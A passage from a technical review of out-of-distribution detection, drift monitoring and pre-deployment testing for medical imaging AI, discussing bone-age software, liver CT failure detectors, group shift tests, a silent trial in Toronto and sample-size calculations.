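Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an image that shows familiar anatomy but comes from unfamiliar equipment, and their benchmarks differ accordingly. Lotfi and colleagues counted 80 scans from a hospital in Bern as familiar, although the model had never trained on images from there. Gutbrod and colleagues held back all the scans from one model of Siemens scanner and counted them as unfamiliar. A detector that flagged every new scanner would lose points in the first benchmark and gain them in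 the second.

A useful model should recognise pneumonia in images from an unfamiliar machine, because the disease is the same. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, argues that training images should vary in quality and protocol so that the model works in real clinics. It presents detection partly as a way to find images for further training. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on everyday photographs and found that none could reject most images of unknown objects without also rejecting many altered images that the model classified correctly. If a hospital replaces its only X-ray machine, a detector that rejects images from unfamiliar equipment could flag every patient's X-ray.

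Gutbrod and colleagues argue for rejecting unfamiliar images. Privacy rules and small collections often prevent developers from gathering images from enough machines, so the model may not generalise. In their view, detecting the shift can then do more good than trying to make the model slightly more robust. They also want researchers to measure detection and generalisation separately, because a combined score doesn't show which of the two failed. The survival models support their position, because modest differences in CT settings came with real losses in performance.

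A compromise is to reject an image only if the particular model is likely to get it wrong. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that this approach needs a robust trained model and doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the images have changed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a related test that uses disagreement between networks to look for harmful changes in groups of images.

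The disagreement is largely about the model's unknown error rate on the new equipment. Suppose a new machine produces 1,000 images and a detector flags them all. If the model would have been wrong on 20, staff check 980 correct answers to find 20 errors, and the model saves them no work. If it would have been wrong on 300, rejecting the images is clearly right. The detector's AUROC is 1.0 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the images should be rejected.

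A hospital often doesn't need a detector to tell that an image comes from a new machine, because the image file usually names the manufacturer and model. It does need labelled images from that machine to measure the error rate. Until it has them, rejecting the machine's images is safer. A low error rate would then justify accepting them as familiar. Detectors are more useful for unannounced changes, such as a new processing preset, but these include the mild changes of tone that current detectors often miss.

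## How well does detection work in clinical use?

Benchmarks test detectors on images that researchers have already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, but the images that reach a model in a hospital are unsorted, and some models return a result for any image. *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (Yi, Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested the free 16Bit bone-age application on 50 images each of children's hands, children's elbows, adult chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned a bone age for all 400 images without a warning, taking about 1.1 seconds per image regardless of what it showed.

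Some of the wrong answers were believable ages. The children in the elbow radiographs were 10.3 years old on average, but the application's estimates averaged 5.2 years. For 50 chest radiographs of children aged one to five, the estimates averaged 11.2 years, and 49 were above five. A doctor who saw only the estimate would have no sign that the software had analysed the wrong image, and might suspect a disorder of growth or puberty.

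Yi and colleagues tested only the free application. 16Bit also sold a version called Physis, which may have included an input check.

### Checking for the wrong body part or view

Wrong images can reach a model through clerical errors. Staff label radiographs by hand, and if a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, they can mislabel a knee as a chest. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, studied what happens when a model receives such mislabelled images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that in eye clinics, photographs of the outer eye, and even chest radiographs, can enter software meant for photographs of the retina.

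Wollek and colleagues trained a standard chest network and tested it on 3,860 images from each of three other collections: mixed body parts, arms and shoulders, and the RSNA children's hands. Without a detector, the network separated these from chest radiographs no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). They then retrained it with added images that were not chest radiographs. The network had 15 outputs, one for each of 14 findings and one for "no finding". It was trained to give a healthy chest a high score for "no finding" and to give a knee or a photograph a low score on all 15 outputs. The software accepts an image only if at least one output exceeds its threshold.

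| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Retrained with other radiographs and photographs | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 |
| Retrained with photographs only | 0.913 |
| Largest logit | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.724 |

The top result slightly overstates performance because the mixed body parts came from a collection that also supplied training images. But the Mahalanobis distance did almost as well without any retraining on unfamiliar images, so the problem of recognising the wrong body part is nearly solved. Developers who sell bone-age models therefore have little technical reason to omit such a check.

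An image of the correct body part taken from the wrong angle is harder to recognise. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a generative network to produce frontal chest radiographs. For each new image, their program searches for the closest match the network can produce and runs a statistical test on the difference. A side view should have no good match. At its best setting, the program flagged 95% of the side views and none of the frontal ones. Its accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 83% for a simple check based on edges and 73.5% for one based on the distribution of greys.

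Accuracy depended heavily on the setting, ranging from 82.5% to 97.5% across the five that Karimi and colleagues report. A hospital that chose its setting in advance might therefore get less than 97.5%. When they reversed the task and looked for frontal images among side views, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

Such checks catch gross mistakes but are not meant to catch acquisition shift. A frontal chest radiograph with an unfamiliar tone curve should pass because it is still a frontal chest radiograph.

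### What bone-age software rejects

BoneXpert has a more detailed check because it outlines each bone and estimates its age separately. It discards a bone if the shape or density looks abnormal, or if the bone's age is too far from the average of the others. The permitted gap is 2.4 years for bone ages above seven and shrinks to 1.2 years at birth. The program needs at least eight of 21 bones (the radius, the ulna and 19 bones of the hand and fingers) to give a result.

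The program also rejects images with a sharpness score above 13 or below 4. This check addresses acquisition shift, because the score responds to edge enhancement and blur, which normalisation cannot remove, but not to linear changes in brightness and contrast. Staff can tell from the message "too sharp" what to fix, and Martin and colleagues report that hospitals commonly switch to milder image processing when they install the program. The program also rejects images of nearly mature hands if the radius is unusable, because only the radius still changes at that age.

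Martin and colleagues report that BoneXpert rejected 0.4% of the RSNA collection, but this rate doesn't count 80 images that were too sharp and four that lacked a usable radius. With these included, BoneXpert would reject 143 images in clinical use, or 1.0%. BoneXpert was trained partly on the RSNA collection, so the rate may be higher on new images.

In *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs*, Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues (2024) ran three commercial products on 306 hand radiographs from Leipzig. *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population* used an older version of BoneXpert that did not cover the youngest children.

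| Study | Program | Images submitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | BoneXpert | 14,036 | 143 (1.0%) |
| *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population* | BoneXpert, older version | 6,056 | 30 (0.5%) |
| *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* | BoneXpert | 260 | 6 (2.3%) |
| Pape and colleagues | BoneXpert | 306 | 7 (2.3%) |
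| Pape and colleagues | BoneView | 306 | 62 (20.3%) |
| Pape and colleagues | PANDA | 306 | 0 |

All 62 of BoneView's rejections were due to age limits rather than image quality. It rejects images of children under three, who accounted for 35 of them, and reports bone ages of 17 and above only as "≥ 17 y", which Pape and colleagues counted as a rejection in the other 27. PANDA analyses any image, in principle even a chest radiograph, and leaves users to check the input, although it warns them if the child's age is outside the intended range. PANDA, which was on sale in Europe in 2024, therefore still had the gap that Yi and colleagues found in a free application in 2021.

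In the age range that accounts for 90% of examinations in Leipzig, the three programs were about equally accurate, with root-mean-square errors between 0.65 and 0.68 years. Accepting every image did not make PANDA less accurate. But all the radiographs came from one Siemens machine in a specialist children's department, and the human readers considered none of them unreadable, so there was little for an input check to reject.

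A low rejection rate can mean that the images were good or that the check missed bad ones. Telling which requires looking for large errors among the accepted images. Martin and colleagues did this with 8,250 images from Tübingen. BoneXpert and the original human reading differed by more than 1.8 years in 121 of them, and three of the researchers re-read these images without knowing either result. BoneXpert differed from the average of their readings by more than 1.5 years in six cases, while the original reading did so in 72. On this evidence, BoneXpert makes very few gross errors, although these images too had been part of its training data.

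The results from Johannesburg are less favourable. An external reader re-read 31 images that BoneXpert had accepted but on which its estimate disagreed with the average of three readers, and sided with the readers in 23 cases. According to the published readings, BoneXpert's estimate was more than 1.5 years above the external reader's in 18 images, or 7% of the 254 it had accepted.

Much of this disagreement may come from how bone age is defined. BoneXpert's main estimate leaves out the small bones of the wrist, which human readers also consider. The program calculated a separate age from the wrist bones for 24 of the 31 hands, and in 20 of them that age was closer to the readers' average than the main estimate was. An image check can't catch this kind of discrepancy, because the program has found and outlined the bones correctly.

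The Johannesburg readers also noticed abnormalities such as fused wrist bones, extra fingers or an old fracture in 22 images, and BoneXpert rejected two of these. The bone age may still be right in the other 20, but a hospital that stopped looking at the radiographs would miss the abnormalities. However, Martin and colleagues cite a survey in which 83% of radiologists who used BoneXpert still looked at the image, mainly for signs of disease.

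### Six detectors on a liver model in hospital use

Failure detection checks whether the model's output is wrong, whatever the image looks like, while an input check tests whether the image is suitable. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested failure detection on a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model outlines the liver on CT scans, which helps doctors measure the liver's volume and plan surgery.

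The team set the detectors' thresholds using one scan each from 400 patients. They tested the detectors internally on one scan each from 400 other patients, and externally on one scan each from 100 patients at 69 outside sites in seven countries. Two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated every outline in both tests from 1 to 5. An outline failed if at least two of the three gave it 3 or less, meaning that at least a tenth of the liver slices needed editing. Thirteen of the 400 internal outlines and five of the 100 external ones failed.

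Three of the detectors used the model's output probabilities: the largest softmax probability, energy, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The other three used disagreement. The liver model consists of five networks trained on different portions of the data, so each scan already comes with five outlines. One detector measured how much the five networks' probabilities varied. Another compared the outlines in pairs, using the Dice coefficient:

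D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the two volumes and |A ∩ B| is their overlap. If one outline encloses 1,500 millilitres and another encloses 1,440 of the same millilitres, D is 2 × 1,440 / 2,940, or 0.98. The coefficient can't tell whether the missing 60 millilitres are a thin layer all round, which hardly matters, or the tip of a lobe. The team's own detector therefore measured the share of the two surfaces that lie within 2 millimetres of each other, averaged over all pairs of outlines. It raised an alert when this average agreement fell below 99.67%.

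| Detector | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | Internal AUROC | External sensitivity | External specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Variation in probabilities | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
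| Pairwise Dice | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface agreement | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The softmax and energy scores did poorly, as they had in the benchmarks on medical images. The energy score missed nine of the 13 internal failures and all five external ones, while surface agreement detected all 18.

It also raised many false alarms. A specificity of 0.88 means that the detector flagged 12% of the 387 good outlines, or about 46. Together with the 13 real failures this makes 59 alerts, of which 22% were right, or roughly one in five. At the external sites there were about 22 false alarms for five failures, which is a similar proportion. In general, if a share π of outputs fail, the share of alerts that are right is

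sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of alerts would be false for a model that fails less often. If the model failed on 13% of scans, 55% of alerts would be correct, but if it failed on 1%, only 8% would be.

Alerts are still useful for liver outlines even though only one in five is correct. A radiologist would check 59 outlines instead of 400, and a wrong outline is usually easy to see. Bone age alerts are harder to check, because the radiologist would have to read the whole hand X-ray again, and two competent readers may differ by half a year.

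The perfect sensitivity is less certain than its published 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 suggests. The team calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the same scans, and resampling can't produce a missed failure when the original sample has none. An exact binomial interval for 13 detected failures out of 13 starts at 75%. For the five external failures it starts at 48%, so they are weak evidence of high sensitivity.

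Another reason for caution is that the detector did worse on the scans used to set its threshold, which contained 52 failures, far more than both tests together. On those scans, the sensitivity and specificity of surface agreement added up to at most 1.64, compared with 1.88 in the internal test. If the specificity was also 0.88 there, the detector caught only 76% of the failures. It probably did worse because one fairly strict radiologist had judged these scans alone. The same radiologist failed about 10% of the outlines in the internal test, while 3% failed by majority vote. The detector may therefore be excellent at finding outlines that most experts reject but only moderately good at finding borderline ones.

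Unusual anatomy seems to have caused most of the failures, rather than unfamiliar equipment. The model most often cut off part of an enlarged left lobe. It also failed on livers with many cysts or metastases, and where the liver lay next to a distended stomach. The external scans came from 31 scanner models by six manufacturers, yet their average rating was almost the same as for the internal scans (4.49 and 4.47). A detector that recognises unfamiliar scanners would probably have flagged many good outlines and missed some of the bad ones.

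The detectors' performance dropped more at the outside sites than the model's did. All six had lower specificity there. With a threshold set at one hospital, surface agreement wrongly flagged 23% of good outlines at the outside sites, compared with 12% at that hospital. The outside sites used different scanners and their patients were about eight years younger, and either difference could explain the drop.

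Setting the thresholds also took a lot of work. A radiologist had to judge 400 outlines to find the 52 failures, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a hospital may have to repeat this work whenever the model changes. The task is harder with a very reliable model because its failures are rare.

### Comparing groups of images

A hospital can also compare a batch of recent images with a reference set, which can reveal changes too small to see in a single image. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and a software update raises its average by 0.2. A detector that scores images one at a time would have an AUROC of only 0.56. But the difference between the averages of two groups of n images has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.045 for 1,000 images in each group. A shift of 0.2 is then about 4.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 100 images in each group,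 it is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

Roschewitz and colleagues' 2025 method for distinguishing types of shift uses two such tests. The output test compares the distributions of the model's scores on the reference images and the new ones. If 80% of reference images score below 0.3 but only 65% of new ones do, the gap at that score is 15 percentage points. The test checks whether the largest gap at any score is too large to be due to chance. The feature test uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers and compares how similar images are within each group and between the groups. It shuffles the images between the groups many times to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

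Using a separate network for detection matters because a model trained to find pneumonia mostly keeps information about pneumonia and may discard signs of the scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues got better detection from networks trained without labels, which summarise an image more generally. One trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images.

The two tests find different things. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues gave these detection rates for batches of 1,000 Spanish chest radiographs:

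| Test | Pneumonia up from 4% to 20% | Women down from 51% to 25% | Philips images down from 42% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

A test at the usual 5% level flags 5% of batches even when nothing has changed, so the output test did not detect the missing women. The two tests together had an average detection rate close to 100%. The scanner change in this experiment was fairly mild, since both machines were already in the reference set and only their proportions changed. Replacing a machine completely should be easier to detect.

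Once the tests have found a difference, the method looks for the cause in three steps:

1. Estimate from the model's scores how common the disease is in the new batch, and redraw the reference set so that the disease is equally common there.
2. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has gone, the cause was a prevalence shift.
3. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test as well. If the scores differed before the adjustment and no longer do, the disease rate has also changed.

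With 500 images, the method correctly named a prevalence shift in 91% of cases on average, and a change in the images in 87%. It recognised a simultaneous change in the disease rate and the share of women in 75%. (For mammography, the batches contained 250 examinations of four images each.)

The method can't tell a new scanner from a new patient population, because both change the images. Information in the image file can help, but Roschewitz and colleagues point out that it reveals changes only in the items somebody monitors. One of the paper's reviewers objected that, without labels, a change in the scores may mean that more patients are sick or that the model performs badly on the new images, and that the first step assumes the two can be separated. Microscopy experiments by Gao and colleagues support this concern, since a new slide scanner made their estimates of the share of dividing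 cells far too low. A wrong estimate in the first step could make a pure scanner change look like a mixture of two changes. Another reviewer noted that the team had not tested whether identifying the type of shift leads to a better correction.

### How long does a hospital have to wait?

Whether group tests are practical depends on how many images they need. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest radiographs taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A test that combined image features and model outputs detected the first wave, but with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the shift.

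Kore and colleagues needed much larger batches than Roschewitz and colleagues to detect a change. When they artificially raised the proportion of men, batches of 500 images never gave a significant result, and batches of 4,000 gave one only when the increase reached 40%. Sensitivity also varied in ways they could not explain. The tests detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Part of the difference between the studies may arise because Kore and colleagues extracted features with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, rather than with a network trained to tell images apart.

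A busy chest department can collect 500 images within days, but bone-age examinations are much less common. The hospital in Leipzig performed 6,183 between 2014 and 2024, or roughly 600 a year. At that rate, collecting 500 images takes about ten months and collecting 4,000 takes nearly seven years. A group test on hand radiographs alone would therefore detect a mild change in processing only long after it had begun to affect children's results, unless several hospitals with the same equipment pooled their images.

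Detecting large changes takes far fewer images. In the Scottish breast-screening study, the AI flagged roughly three times as many women after the manufacturer's software upgrade. Counting positive results in the first 100 women after the upgrade would have shown the change on each machine.

### When an alarm does not mean harm

A group test can also be too sensitive. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran two public chest networks on radiographs altered in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, contrast, gamma, noise and blur. A test on the networks' features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%.

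The team then changed the features in ways that could not affect the network's output. A network's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If two features have weights of 2 and −1, raising the first by 1 and the second by 2 changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0. A network with 1,024 features and five outputs has many such combinations. The feature test raised a false alarm for all six changes of this kind, while the output test raised none.

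Badea and colleagues also found that an output measure, the average change in the networks' probabilities, best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. The feature measures predicted these increases no better than a simple average of past losses did. However, a feature measure best predicted losses in AUROC. Neither network had reached the team's own minimum AUROC of 0.75 on the unaltered images, so the study can't show how often alarms would be harmless with a good clinical model.

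The best response to an alarm is therefore to label a sample of recent images and measure the model's errors on them, as Kore and colleagues also recommend. Automatic correction is riskier because the detected change may be harmless.

### Evidence from routine use

The one clear report of a monitoring system catching a real change in daily operation concerns blood tests. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services in Israel monitored the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the system detected a shift in the values of one enzyme, which staff traced to a test kit introduced that March. The enzyme had little influence on the model, so the shift did no known damage. Monitoring these inputs was also easier than monitoring images, because the system had to track only a few dozen numbers with known meanings.

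As of December 2026, there appears to be no published prospective evaluation of an OOD detector or drift monitor on radiographs. BoneXpert's check has run in hospitals for years, but the studies of its rejections looked back at stored images, as did the liver study and the work in Mississauga. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring of radiology AI in practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal user feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. Retrospective studies can count how many alerts would have been right, but they can't show whether busy staff keep checking alerts when four out of five are false, or whether the checks prevent errors that a radiologist would otherwise have missed.

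## What should a model be tested on before a hospital uses it?

A monitoring system can raise an alarm only after unfamiliar images have reached the model, and it may take months to detect a mild change. A hospital can find many of these problems earlier by testing the model before doctors rely on its output. It needs several kinds of test because each misses different problems.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
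|---|---|---|
| External test set | Whether accuracy carries over to other hospitals | Conditions that none of those hospitals had |
| Results by scanner, software version and protocol | A weakness that the average hides | Weaknesses in groups with few images |
| Leaving out one scanner at a time | The likely loss on an unfamiliar machine | Machines unlike any in the collection |
| Stress test | Which changes the model tolerates, and how far | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |
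| Same patient or phantom on two devices | The effect of the device alone | Which of two different answers is right |
| Silent trial | Faults in the hospital's own equipment, files and software | How doctors would act on the output |

### New patients, and separate results for each machine

An external test set should contain new patients as well as new images. Pritha and colleagues measured how much this matters using microscope images of lymph nodes. A classifier using DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 0.998 when they split small patches of the slides at random between training and testing, but 0.849 when they kept each patient's patches together in either training or testing. Patches from one slide look alike, so the random split probably let the classifier score higher by recognising the slide.

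An average over many machines can hide a model's poor performance on one of them. If a bone-age model has a MAD of 6 months on 900 radiographs from an old machine and 10 months on 100 from a new one, the overall MAD is only 6.4 months. *Deploying radiology AI that works, helps and endures*, a summary of a 2025 framework by Shah and colleagues, recommends separate results for each scanner, site and patient group. Each software version needs separate results too, as the Scottish mammography upgrade showed. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) advises British hospitals to record the version numbers of all equipment that supplies images to an AI tool.

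The choice of cases also affects the result. Testing on consecutive patients shows how many false alarms staff would face, while testing on a set enriched with positive cases gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then 90% of alerts are correct in an enriched set where half the patients are sick, but only 16% are correct among consecutive patients of whom 2% are sick. A hospital that tested only on the enriched set would badly underestimate the extra work from false alarms.

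### What a left-out scanner can reveal

A developer can test a model on unfamiliar scanners by training it on images from all scanners but one, testing it on images from the one left out, and repeating this for each scanner. This requires retraining the model, so a hospital buying a finished product has to ask the developer for the results.

The cropping error in the liver-fibrosis audit came to light this way. Pritha and colleagues then tested whether ordinary validation would miss other faults. They corrupted the measurements from one scanner in 24 ways, for example by replacing them with zeros or shifting them all by a fixed amount. In ordinary validation, where every scanner contributed to training, the random forest's C index changed by no more than 0.013. When they left the corrupted scanner out of training, it fell by up to 0.090. If the corruption was more common in sicker patients,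 the C index on the corrupted scanner could even rise in ordinary validation, by as much as 0.046, because the forest learned to use the corruption as a sign of disease.

Small groups can change the result of such comparisons by chance. One scanner in the audit had only five examinations without substantial scarring. Across six combinations of scanner and task, averaging the network's and the forest's scores seemed better than using the network alone, with a mean AUROC of 0.651 against 0.627. Without the combination that depended on those five examinations, the network alone scored higher, with 0.639 against 0.628. The C index, the team's main measure, is less affected by this problem because it uses every patient.

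The test should cover the model's decision threshold as well as how well it ranks patients. At the default threshold of 0.5, the network's accuracy for cirrhosis on the three left-out scanners was 62%, 39% and 48%, exactly the accuracy of labeling every patient free of cirrhosis. Choosing a threshold for each scanner using its own labels raised accuracy to 64%, 74% and 71%.

### Stress tests with realistic ranges

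The stress test of the 16Bit model included upside-down hands, but errors on these images are a poor guide to errors in everyday use. A hospital can get more relevant results by testing the model over the range of variation found in its own archive. To find that range, a program can measure the hand's average grey level, contrast, noise and sharpness, and the angle of the middle finger, in each hand radiograph from the past year.

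Suppose an image's average grey level is typically 120, lies between 95 and 150 in 95% of the images, and ranges from 80 to 180 overall. For a moderate test, the hospital would darken a typical image by up to 25 levels and brighten it by up to 30. For an extreme test, it would darken the image by 40 levels and brighten it by 60. It should also combine alterations, because a new machine may change brightness, noise and sharpness together.

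Much of this testing needs no new readings by experts. The program can compare the estimate for each altered copy of an image with the estimate for the original, and a large difference means that at least one estimate is wrong. But archived images can't represent a machine the hospital hasn't bought yet. To test for that machine, the hospital needs sample images from the manufacturer or from another hospital that has one.

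### The same subject on two devices

Pairing removes the differences between patients, so it needs far fewer of them. Suppose a bone-age model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 months from child to child, but its estimates for the same hand on two machines differ with a standard deviation of only 3 months. To measure the average effect of the machine to within 1 month either way, a hospital needs

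(1.96 × 3)² ≈ 35

children X-rayed on both machines. If it compares different children on each machine, it needs

2 × (1.96 × 8)² ≈ 492

children per machine. Volunteers can have two ultrasound or MRI examinations without any ionising radiation. For radiographs, a hospital can use a phantom or process one raw exposure in two ways. A phantom test needs several exposures on each device, because Transpara's scores for an unmoved breast phantom varied widely even at fixed settings.

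A similar design works for updates to the AI software. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an audit of a program that counts and measures lung nodules on CT. Staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans, so any disagreement had to come from the software. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and for about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. The audit doesn't establish which version was more accurate. That would require a reference measurement.

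### A silent trial that caught a broken model

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, to predict whether a child will need surgery for an obstruction or will recover without it. A reliable prediction could spare some children repeated scans and a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter.

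The team developed the model on 1,643 kidney examinations of 294 children and set its threshold to reach 90% sensitivity. On a random fifth of these examinations, the AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 new examinations of 150 children. The AUROC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The images also looked different, although they had been cropped and normalised in the same way. The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, which barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, which discard no detail. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the lost AUROC.

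| Model | Test images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original set | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Re-saved as JPEG, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
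| Retrained on both sets, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
| Retrained on both sets, age and side added | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Kwong and colleagues don't explain why the file format mattered so much. The published confidence interval for the AUROC in the failed test is 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every kidney the same score. A wrong range of pixel values would cause this more readily than a small loss of detail would. For example, some programs read one format on a scale of 0 to 255 and another on a scale of 0 to 1.

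The mix of ultrasound machines had also changed. Philips's share of examinations fell from 60% in the original data to 23% in the first silent trial, while Toshiba's rose from 31% to 53%. This change was at most a minor cause of the collapse, because performance recovered after the file format was changed, but someone looking for acquisition shift might well have blamed it.

An external test set might not have revealed this fault. If another hospital had sent JPEGs, the model could have done well on them and still failed in the clinic. The silent trial found the fault because it used files from the hospital's own systems.

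After the repair, the model still flagged about seven in ten unobstructed kidneys in the first trial. The team retrained it on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations of 202 children. Specificity rose to just over 50%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. The team needed the second trial because it had tried several remedies on the first trial's images and could have picked one that worked on those images only by chance.

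In the second trial, sensitivity was 96% on Philips machines, 97% on Toshiba and 100% on Samsung. The Samsung figure comes from only 17 examinations, all classified correctly, and its exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 80%. Even that is too optimistic, because the interval assumes independent examinations and many children had several. The 75 examinations of obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children.

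A silent trial can't show whether doctors would follow a wrong prediction or ignore a right one. The correct answer may also not be known until later. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, a decision that also depends on the surgeon and the family.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

A hospital should decide what counts as a failure before it runs a test. Otherwise it is tempting to accept any result, especially after paying for the software. For a bone-age model, the pass mark could limit both the rise in MAD and the rise in clinically significant errors at each level of alteration. The figures below are examples, and a hospital's radiologists and endocrinologists would need to choose their own.

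| Level of alteration | Largest tolerated rise in MAD | Largest tolerated rise in clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Within the middle half of the hospital's images | 0.5 months | 2 percentage points |
| Within the middle 95% | 1 month | 3 percentage points |
| As extreme as any image the hospital accepts | 2 months, or the software rejects the image | 5 percentage points, or the software rejects the image |

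A 1-month rise in the model's error is fairly small, since two specialists' bone-age readings of the same hand differ by about 6.6 months on average. The hospital also needs a limit on the error for unaltered images, because a model that is already inaccurate may get no worse when images are altered.

A third limit should cover individual children. If an alteration adds 20 months to the error for 50 hands out of 1,000 and doesn't change the rest, the MAD rises by 1 month. It rises by the same amount if every hand's error grows by 1 month, which would matter little. So the hospital could also require that no more than, say, 1% of estimates change by more than 12 months.

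The decision should rest on the confidence interval for the rise in MAD, rather than on whether the rise is statistically significant. If the tolerated rise is 1 month, the model passes if the whole interval is below 1 month and fails if the whole interval is above it.

| Hands tested | Observed rise in MAD | 95% interval | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.3 months | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.009 | Pass |
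| 200 | 0.3 months | −0.25 to 0.85 | 0.29 | Pass |
| 50 | 0.3 months | −0.81 to 1.41 | 0.60 | Undecided |
| 50 | 1.0 months | −0.11 to 2.11 | 0.08 | Undecided |
| 1,200 | 1.5 months | 1.27 to 1.73 | below 0.001 | Fail |

The rise in the first row is highly statistically significant because the test is large, but it amounts to about nine days of bone age. The rise in the fourth row isn't significant, but the true rise could be 2 months. A hospital that looked only at p-values would reject the first model and might accept the fourth.

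Measuring changes in classification takes more images. If an alteration makes 6 of 200 classifications wrong and corrects 2 others, clinically significant errors rise by 2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so a rise above the 3-point limit can't be ruled out. With the same proportions in 1,000 hands, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, which is still slightly above the limit at its upper end.

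### How many cases are enough?

For a model that detects disease, the number of positive cases limits what a test of sensitivity can show. Suppose a new scanner has supplied 50 positive cases and the model finds 45 of them. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for an observed share p in n cases:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The model might miss 4 in 100 sick patients or 21 in 100, and the test can't tell which.

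| Positive cases | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

If 2% of patients have the disease, collecting 50 positive cases takes about 2,500 consecutive patients. A hospital with three scanners needs three times as many to measure the model's performance on each scanner with the same precision.

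The number of cases needed depends on the pass mark. If the hospital requires the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% needs roughly 360 positive cases for an 80% chance of passing. With 50 positive cases, the same model would have to detect at least 48 to pass, and would usually fail. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (2025) recommends calculating the sample size beforehand and, where possible, making it large enough for the subgroups too.

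### What professional bodies recommend

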